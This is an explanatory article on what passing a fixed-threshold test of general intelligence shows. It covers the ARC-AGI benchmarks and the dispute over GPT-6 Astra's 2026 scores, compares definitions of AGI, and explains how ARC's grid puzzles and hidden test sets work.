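# Benchmarks of general intelligence: what passing a fixed-threshold test shows

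## What it means to pass a test of general intelligence

Benchmarks of general intelligence test how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system handles unfamiliar problems. Most AI benchmarks cover one skill, such as translating text or repairing software. The tasks in a benchmark of general intelligence are meant to be a sample from a much wider range, so a high score is supposed to predict good performance on tasks outside the test. Designers usually keep the test items secret, and some set a passing score in advance. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term that authors define differently but that generally means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

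### The announcement of September 2026

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A test is saturated when the best systems all score so high that their scores no longer differ meaningfully. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. When the games were released six months earlier, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

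The foundation, ARC Prize, published its own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on the same day. In it, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, confirmed that Astra scored 99.9% with software that keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. He called the result a step change. The games require players to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and reach goals in it without instructions, and Kamradt wrote that "Astra clears this bar." He also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", reasoning that the games' tightly bounded format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, does not represent the complexity of the real world.

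OpenAI did not claim AGI in its announcement either. Its president, Greg Brockman, made the claim at a press briefing as his own opinion, and reports of it vary in strength. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), quoted him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is firmer than the article's text, which quotes him as saying "I think we're there" and includes a remark that readers should decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack that M.G. Siegler reproduced.

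Three days later Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. That link is hard to find in the record. None of the quotations above mentions ARC-AGI-3, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, connected Brockman's remark with the model's ability to operate a computer as a person would. Forlini's article also gives the score for the standard run as 66%, but the foundation published 62.7%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported both scores and the foundation's caveat correctly.

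Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, went further than Brockman on 6 September, when he posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange.

Kamradt wrote that the foundation had made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". That phrase is in neither the technical paper nor the launch post, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), though someone may have said it elsewhere, for instance at the launch event. The foundation had suggested otherwise on an older page from the development period, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote there that AGI has arrived once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and it presented the games as the measure of that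 efficiency. In the 99.9% setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The two positions are compatible if "learning efficiency" covers every skill that people can learn, as it does in the technical paper's definition of AGI. A reader of the older page could still have expected a different verdict in September.

### Benchmarks, hidden items and pass marks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The simplest score is the share of tasks that a system gets right. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, so a system that finishes a game with many unnecessary moves scores low on that game.

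A threshold, or pass mark, is a score fixed in advance that a system must reach to pass. The ARC Prize contests of 2024 and 2025 offered a grand prize to any team that reached 85%, but nobody claimed it. The winning team in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Outside the contest, OpenAI now reports a score of 95.0% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the pass mark for the test of the same name by comparison with people. A system passes if it is at least as efficient with its moves as the human baseline, averaged over all the unpublished games, which it must be seeing for the first time.

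The words "for the first time" are important because a language model can repeat an answer if its training text included the question and its answer. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every published ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying the recorded moves of human players. The program has no understanding of the games and could not play a new one.

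Designers therefore use a held-out test set, made up of items they keep from the developers of the systems under test. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 unpublished ones, of which 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The foundation sends the semi-private games to companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak. It uses the fully private games for its prize competition, and they run only where no outsider can record them. Both of Astra's published scores come from the semi-private games.

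Keeping a test's items secret is enough for many purposes. A student who works through hundreds of past algebra papers and then does well on a new one has learned algebra, which is what the exam was meant to test. But a test of generality should measure performance on tasks that nobody has prepared for in this way. Kamradt raised this problem in a talk about AI systems that play Pokémon, and the write-up in *Measuring AGI* (Kamradt 2025) asks how much evidence of general intelligence a system provides by finishing a familiar game. It probably doesn't provide much, given how many guides to Pokémon are on the web. ARC Prize's model test-taker is a person who arrives at its testing centre knowing nothing about ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation took care to find such people. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that staff never mentioned the foundation or AI testing to participants.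 AI companies can't be kept uninformed in the same way, because once a benchmark is famous, every developer knows what sort of puzzle to expect, whether or not anyone trains for it.

### The inference in six premises

To get from "it passed" to "it is generally capable", one has to accept six things:

1. **The items were unseen.** Neither the test items nor their answers reached the system before or during the test. The usual word for a failure here is contamination.
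2. **Nobody specially prepared the system for this kind of item.** A company can generate thousands of imitation puzzles and train on those, without a single real one leaking. If the training raises the score and does not help on other tasks, the result is overfitting.
3. **The score belongs to the system said to be capable.** A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that sets its prompt, tools and memory, and some of the credit may be due to that software or to the people who wrote it.
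4. **The pass mark separates general from non-general systems.** A mark can be so low that narrow systems clear it, or so high that ordinary people fail.
5. **Right answers come from the intended ability.** There may be a shortcut to the answers that the designers overlooked.
6. **That ability extends to other tasks.** Skill at learning small grid games might or might not come with skill at running a laboratory or settling a legal dispute.

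Four sections first explain what people mean by general intelligence and how the main tests work. The later sections then evaluate these premises in order.

Most of the September dispute is about these six premises. Constantin's complaint about the two scores disputes premise 3. Kamradt's own caveat, that the games are bounded and the world is not, concerns premise 6. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes another point about premise 6, that OpenAI published no Astra score on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, although its Charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Marcus's objection to Huang comes before all six premises, because without a definition they have no conclusion to support.

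Rejecting a premise does not show that the system lacks general ability. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may still know the subject well, but the exam result is no longer good evidence of that.

### Evidence and proof

Passing a test can be evidence for general ability without establishing it, though people who argue over a passed test often confuse the two claims. A pass is evidence for general ability whenever general systems are more likely to pass than non-general ones. It establishes general ability only if, after the pass, the system is very unlikely to be non-general.

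Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how far apart the two can be. Write G for "the system is general". Then

P(G given a pass) = P(pass given G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass given G) × P(G) + P(pass given not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose that a general system would pass the test 95% of the time, and that before the test someone gives a system a 10% probability of being general. How much a pass should change that probability then depends on how often a non-general system would pass. If that rate is 5%, then out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 are general and 95 of them pass, while 900 are not general and 45 of them pass. General systems account for 95 of the 140 passes, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 68%.

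Now suppose that developers have prepared their systems specially for this kind of puzzle, so that half of the non-general ones pass. There are then 450 false passes instead of 45, and a pass raises the probability that a system is general to only about 17%. The pass is still evidence of generality, but it is weak, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether the systems had been specially prepared.

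| How often a non-general system passes | Probability of G after a pass | Probability of G after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

A test would have to pass only about one non-general system in a thousand to come close to establishing that a system is general from a starting probability of 10%. Failures of premises 1, 2 and 5 all raise the figure in the first column, because leaked items, special training and shortcuts can each let a non-general system pass. The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 50% would end at 95% in the second row and at about 66% in the third, so two people can agree on every fact about a test run and still reasonably disagree about how likely the system is to be general.

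These rates are invented for illustration. Real rates are not available, because measuring them would require AI systems already known to be general or not general. Human testers are the closest substitute for general systems, and a 95% pass rate is too high for them. ARC Prize reports that 10 out of 10 people finished one of the public games, but only 2 out of 12 finished another.

The values in the last column hardly change. If general systems nearly always pass a test, failing it is strong evidence against generality, even if special preparation has spoiled the test. This largely explains the foundation's conduct in 2026. In April, with every model near zero, it wrote of its data on human players: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Chollet had argued at the launch that a true AGI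 would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. His argument makes passing a necessary condition for AGI but leaves open whether other systems could also pass, so in September the foundation could reasonably be confident about failures and cautious about a success.

This asymmetry has a limit. The starting probability is the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is. If a fail would have lowered the probability, a pass has to raise it, though perhaps by very little. Anyone who cited the low scores of March as evidence that AI was not general therefore has to count Astra's score as some evidence that it is.

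### Two earlier pass marks

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. Others later treated this prediction as a pass mark. In June 2014 the organisers of a contest run by the University of Reading announced that a chatbot had met it by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. The chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave it an excuse for evasions and mistakes, and few researchers were impressed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a stronger result: interrogators took the language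 model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. Jones and Bergen described the game as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In the terms of the table, he thought a non-general system had close to zero chance of passing. He gave up this guess in 1996, after an earlier version of IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, and that he now realised it did not. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess.

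## What is meant by general intelligence

Mark Gubrud first used the term artificial general intelligence in 1997, to describe systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of operations". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book, which also requires that a general system can learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was created. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and adds that people now often use the term loosely for any highly capable AI.

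Goertzel's requirement makes a large difference to testing. Someone who cares only about what a system can do will want a test of many skills, however the system acquired them, but someone who cares about learning has to know how much practice went into a score. Authors also disagree about how capable a system must be to count as generally intelligent. Among the definitions that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects, Gary Marcus's requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

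### Efficiency at learning new skills

The ARC-AGI tests are based on a definition of intelligence centred on learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because a developer can raise that skill by building in knowledge of the task or training on more examples. He imagines a table that stores game situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well but would be useless at anything else. His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

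Chollet therefore equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In words, it is the rate at which a system turns what it knew at the start and what it met in practice into skill at tasks that practice did not fully prepare it for. In symbols, slightly simplified:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the tester places on solving it.
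- C is one possible course of training and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the system reaches θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets about half the credit.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training examples.
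- P, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start.
- E, the experience, is the relevant new information that training offers the system, added up step by step.

Chollet measures generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) by the length of computer programs. The complexity of a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. GD is the length of the shortest program that produces the test solution from the training solution and the initial system, divided by the test solution's complexity. (Chollet describes GD as the share that training "explains", but his formula gives the share that training leaves unexplained.) If the simplest program that fits the practice examples also passes the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to I, his measure of intelligence, however high the score. No general procedure can calculate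 these shortest lengths, so nobody can calculate I exactly for a real system. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to designing tests.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalize, because it has already covered every position it could face. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photos the program was not trained on. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developer did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would show broad generalization. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly some other animals.

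A task can be new to a system but familiar to the person who built it. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Evans knew the type of puzzle and had put a method for solving it into the program, so in Chollet's view Evans, rather than the program, solved the test. Chollet calls success on tasks new to the system "system-centric generalization", and success on tasks new to both the system and its developer "developer-aware generalization". He wants tests of general intelligence to measure developer-aware generalization.

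Whether a system passes under this definition would depend on a comparison with people. The tester would fix a level of skill, choose tasks unknown to the system and its developers, check that the system and the people start with similar knowledge, and then compare how much experience each needs to reach that level. ARC Prize also defines AGI by comparison with people, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

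*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Oddly, Chollet's formula would give a very low score to a system that could do everything from the start, because it would have nothing left to learn. Chollet replies that he does not claim to have found the "one true" definition, only one that helps researchers build better tests. That seems a fair defence of a research tool, but a low value of I would still not show that a system is incapable.

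The priors cause more trouble in practice. Chollet concedes that measuring them fully is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". ARC assumes only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, goals, number and space that people have from early childhood. A language model trained on much of the web has far more prior knowledge than that, so read literally, his rule would exclude every language model that has taken an ARC-AGI test.

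One possible reply is that P counts only knowledge relevant to the task, and most of the web is irrelevant to small grid puzzles. This is reasonable for a new kind of puzzle, but less so as the training data includes more imitations of it. Prior knowledge also affects how to interpret GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on nearly every level, but the number of moves measures only experience within a game, not the knowledge Astra brought to it.

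### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a fly and a computer program. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they treat every situation as an exchange in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The intelligence of an agent π is then

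Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Some environments must get more weight than others, because equal weights cannot be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligence involves preferring simple explanations. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an IQ test counts only 10 as correct.

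No finite test can compute Υ, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure can calculate K, just as none can calculate Chollet's program lengths. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in a large sample of simulated environments, replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a test of this kind. Such a test gives an estimate of Υ, but the definition sets no pass mark. The closest equivalent to passing would be a higher estimate than a person gets in the same environments. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible Υ.

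Hutter himself helped to prove the most damaging objection to Υ, which is that an agent's score can depend entirely on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. A change of language alters K by no more than a constant, which usually matters little. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a language that gives most of the weight to an environment in which an agent that departs from one arbitrary way of behaving never gets any reward again. With a suitable choice of language, any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

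These languages are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to choose a sensible one, and Leike and Hutter wrote that "no answer is in sight". The preference for simplicity has also drawn criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to base intelligence on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The example from IQ tests only partly answers these critics, because it shows what examiners reward rather than what succeeds in the world.

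### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Meeting this definition would take a record of AI systems doing most of the work that people are now paid for, better than people do it and without close supervision. No puzzle score could show this. A sample of work tasks such as GDPval is closer to this evidence than a set of games, but success at separate tasks does not show that a system could hold down a job.

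OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a simpler threshold of $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions this threshold and objects that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. The objection is decisive against a profit threshold but much weaker against the Charter's definition, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most work.

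The Charter's definition has a different weakness because it refers to the economy as well as to the machine. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the value of a kind of work may fall once machines can do it cheaply. A thousand narrow systems, each built for one occupation, might together satisfy the definition even though none of them is general. A defender could say that the Charter is about the point at which AI transforms society, and that losing a job to AI affects a worker the same way whether or not the system is general. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with the problem by using a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people. A system could meet their definition of AGI long before it qualified as Replacement AI.

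### Definitions based on human intelligence tests

Psychologists have an established meaning for "general intelligence", and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate has drawn so little on that meaning. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed a general factor, g, to account for these correlations. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis for nearly all the main IQ tests of recent decades, has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that, in these terms, general intelligence is the ability that covers all cognitive tasks.

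Spearman's g describes how people differ from one another, so finding it requires results from many test-takers. A single machine's scores can't reveal a general factor and can only show how the machine compares with people on each ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues make that kind of comparison. For them, an AI counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt human tests for ten broad abilities, allot 10 points to each, and treat a total of 100 as AGI. These are the results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

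| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

ARC puzzles come under on-the-spot reasoning, which also covers deduction, planning and working out what other people think. Even a system with a perfect ARC score would therefore earn fewer than 10 of the 100 points for its performance on those puzzles.

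Adding up the points can hide a serious gap. GPT-5 has 57 points despite a zero for storing new long-term memories. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give it a total of zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues on these grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain and that a simple average is the wrong summary. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They write that a system with 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The problem affects only totals below 100, since a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100.

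Legg and Hutter raised a more basic objection in 2007. Human intelligence tests are designed on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. This is true of people, but a computer could be such a bundle. It could get a respectable IQ score and still be almost useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by describing kinds of task instead of fixing a list of questions, so that examiners can reword items or write new ones. Rewording catches memorized answers, but it is less effective when a developer trains a system on all the published kinds of task.

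*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and rates the psychometric family highly for its long record of test construction and its clearly specified comparison group. It also cautions that, although the theory is independent of AI, people chose the tests, weights and pass mark with AI in mind.

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose stricter testing conditions. Their list also has ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They want secret tasks, an outside auditor, and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile gives the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. A system above the median on all ten would match at least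 half the sample on each ability. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. In March 2026 nobody could run the full test, because good tasks were lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single pass mark with a scale. "Competent" means performing at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than all of them. The scheme rates the general-purpose models of around 2024 at a lower level, "Emerging". It separately classes each system as narrow or general, where a general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.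 The Go program AlphaGo is therefore rated "Virtuoso" but narrow.

On this scale, a system passes one level at a time, and "Competent AGI" requires median performance on most tasks in the general range. ARC-AGI-3 compares a system with the median player. If members of the public count as skilled players, Astra's result would support a rating of at least "Competent" on a narrow set of tasks.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues' scheme grades performance finely but classes generality only as narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes and explains that the newer one depends on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes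 a smaller change, adding a "broad" column between narrow and general. Both changes remove the sudden jump from narrow to general, but neither supplies a way to count tasks. Without one, it is hard to say whether a system that plays fifty grid games has mastered fifty tasks or one. Morris and colleagues' phrase "most tasks" also lacks a way to count them.

### Whether any intelligence is general

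Some critics argue that no intelligence can be general without qualification. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem has the same weight. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight.

Chollet agrees that the problems found in our universe are a special selection, but argues that human intelligence is still specialized. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. They can solve puzzles in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but effectively cannot solve them in four. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well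 at running, swimming and throwing, and human bodies can climb Mount Everest although they evolved for the savanna, but no amount of fitness prepares anyone for the surface of Venus.

Chollet concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks, and that the sensible range for AI is the human one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single absolute scale that didn't rely on humans. Leike and Hutter's theorem supports Chollet's view. If the choice of programming language can put almost any agent at the top of the scale, then choosing a language is a hidden way of choosing which tasks matter, a choice Chollet makes openly. Definitions that compare AI with people still largely hold if generality is relative, provided that "general" means about as broad as people are. The designer of a test then has to say how much of the human range its tasks represent.

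### One score, two histories

Suppose that systems A and B both score 85% on new puzzles. A practised on a thousand puzzles of the same kind, and B on a hundred million. On Chollet's definition A is more intelligent if the two had similar priors. With invented values, and with the same ω and θ for both systems, the comparison might look like this:

| System | GD | P | E | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
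| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| A with a built-in puzzle solver | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

B has a lower GD because, after so much practice, little in the test is new to it. B saw 100,000 times as many puzzles as A, but its experience is only 16 times A's because a repeated lesson stops counting once the system has absorbed it. E can exceed 1 because the same lesson counts again each time a slow learner fails to absorb it. The last row shows why the priors matter. If A's developer had written most of the solution into the program, A would need hardly any practice and would still be no more intelligent than B.

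Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the two finished systems are equal on these puzzles, so their ranking depends on their rewards in other environments. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or looks up answers in a gigantic table. But an agent that learns slowly earns less reward if it has to learn during the test, so A would score higher in environments where both have to start from scratch.

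OpenAI's Charter defines general intelligence by performance at economically valuable work. Few people solve puzzles for a living, so neither system's 85% counts toward meeting that definition. A's faster learning would count only if it carried over to work for which a hundred million examples don't exist. On Morris and colleagues' scale, both systems reach the same level on the puzzles, and both remain narrow unless they also do well on other kinds of tasks. A might have an advantage on the scale's requirement that general systems learn new skills.

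The psychometric ranking depends on how strict the examiner is. Equal scores would normally earn equal points, but an examiner who knew about B's hundred million puzzles could reasonably refuse it the points, because Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned patterns.

Real systems also differ in this way, though less clearly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 ARC Prize needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, a much smaller program, had no large-scale training beforehand. It trained on each puzzle while trying to solve it, and scored between 20% and 34% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Under Chollet's rules, a fair comparison requires both systems to reach the same level of skill on the same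 tasks, so these results don't yet show that CompressARC learns more efficiently, though it appears to.

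## How the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and their secret test sets work

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. Each puzzle, or task, begins with pairs of grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid (the input) into the second (the output). The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

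Some tasks have more than one test input. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), a paper by two contestants, reports 172 test inputs across the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell has the right colour. The score for a task is the share of its test inputs that the solver gets right, and the overall score is the average over all tasks.

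### A worked puzzle

The following puzzle is a made-up example, easier than the ones in ARC-AGI-2. Letters stand for colours (B blue, R red, G green, Y yellow) and dots for black cells.

```
Pair 1:   B B . .        R R . .
          B B . .   →    R R . .
          . . . .        . . . .
          . . . R        . . . .
```

Pair 2:   B . . .        . . . .
          . . . .   →    . . . .
          . . . .        . . . .
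          . G G G        . B B B

Pair 3:   . G . . Y      . Y . . .
          G G G . Y      Y Y Y . .
          . G . . Y  →   . Y . . .
          . . . . Y      . . . . .
          . . . . .      . . . . .

Test:     . R . . . .
          . R . . . .
          . R R R . .  →   ?
          . . . . . B
          . . . . . B
```

In the first pair, a blue square turns red and a single red cell disappears. Several rules would explain this, such as blue always turning red, or the shape in the top left taking the colour of the other shape. In the second pair, the blue cell in the top left disappears and a green bar at the bottom turns blue, which rules out both.

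The bigger shape now seems to take the colour of the smaller one, which then vanishes. But "bigger" could mean longer or having more cells. In the third pair, the yellow line is longer (four cells against three), while the green plus sign has more cells (five against four). The plus sign survives, so "bigger" means having more cells.

In the test input, the red L has five cells and the blue bar has two, so the answer is a grid of five rows and six columns with a blue L where the red one was and black everywhere else. Guessing would be hopeless even for a solver that knew the size of the output, because there are 10³⁰ ways to fill 30 cells with ten colours. The median input in the public evaluation set is larger, at 361 cells.

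### The shortcuts that the format blocks

Every task is supposed to have its own rule. If rules recurred, a developer could write a solver for each one, and the score would measure the developer's work, as it did with Evans's ANALOGY program. When choosing tasks for ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared the candidates side by side and looked for any two that a single program could probably solve (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*). The rules still share ingredients such as symmetry, counting and movement, so a developer can prepare for these without knowing any of the hidden rules.

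The median task has three example pairs, too few for ordinary statistical learning, which might need thousands of examples of a rule. Developers have partly got around this by generating more examples. One program, re-arc, can produce unlimited new examples of the rules in the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It can't do this for the hidden tasks, because nobody outside ARC Prize knows their rules.

The puzzles use only core knowledge, with no language or facts about the world, so a system can't score well by recalling facts. This also makes the puzzles fair to people with different educations. When Chollet and his colleagues tested ARC-AGI-2 tasks on members of the public, neither programming skill nor mathematical background was clearly related to success.

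A puzzle can also have a shortcut that gives the right answer without the rule. Nguyen and Trinh wrote twelve simple solvers to catch such shortcuts in puzzles they had generated, and rejected any puzzle that one of the twelve could solve. One solver copies the output of an earlier pair, another swaps two colours, and another crops away the background. People write ARC's own tasks and reviewers check them, so protection against shortcuts depends more on human judgement.

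### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-2 has two public sets and two hidden ones:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format and training systems |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | Contest standings and commercial models' scores |
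| Private | 120 | ARC Prize | Final contest ranking |

Nguyen and Trinh give the figure of 1,000 training tasks. In *ARC Prize 2025*, their report on that year's contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) mention only 400, which they took from ARC-AGI-1. The training tasks vary in difficulty, and many are easy. The foundation matched the difficulty of the other three sets, so that people's average success rates on them differed by no more than one percentage point. If a system does much better on the public evaluation set than on the hidden ones, harder puzzles are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

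As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the foundation has to trust companies not to keep copies of the semi-private tasks. The private tasks avoid this risk, but they can only be used to test systems that can run on the contest's own machines.

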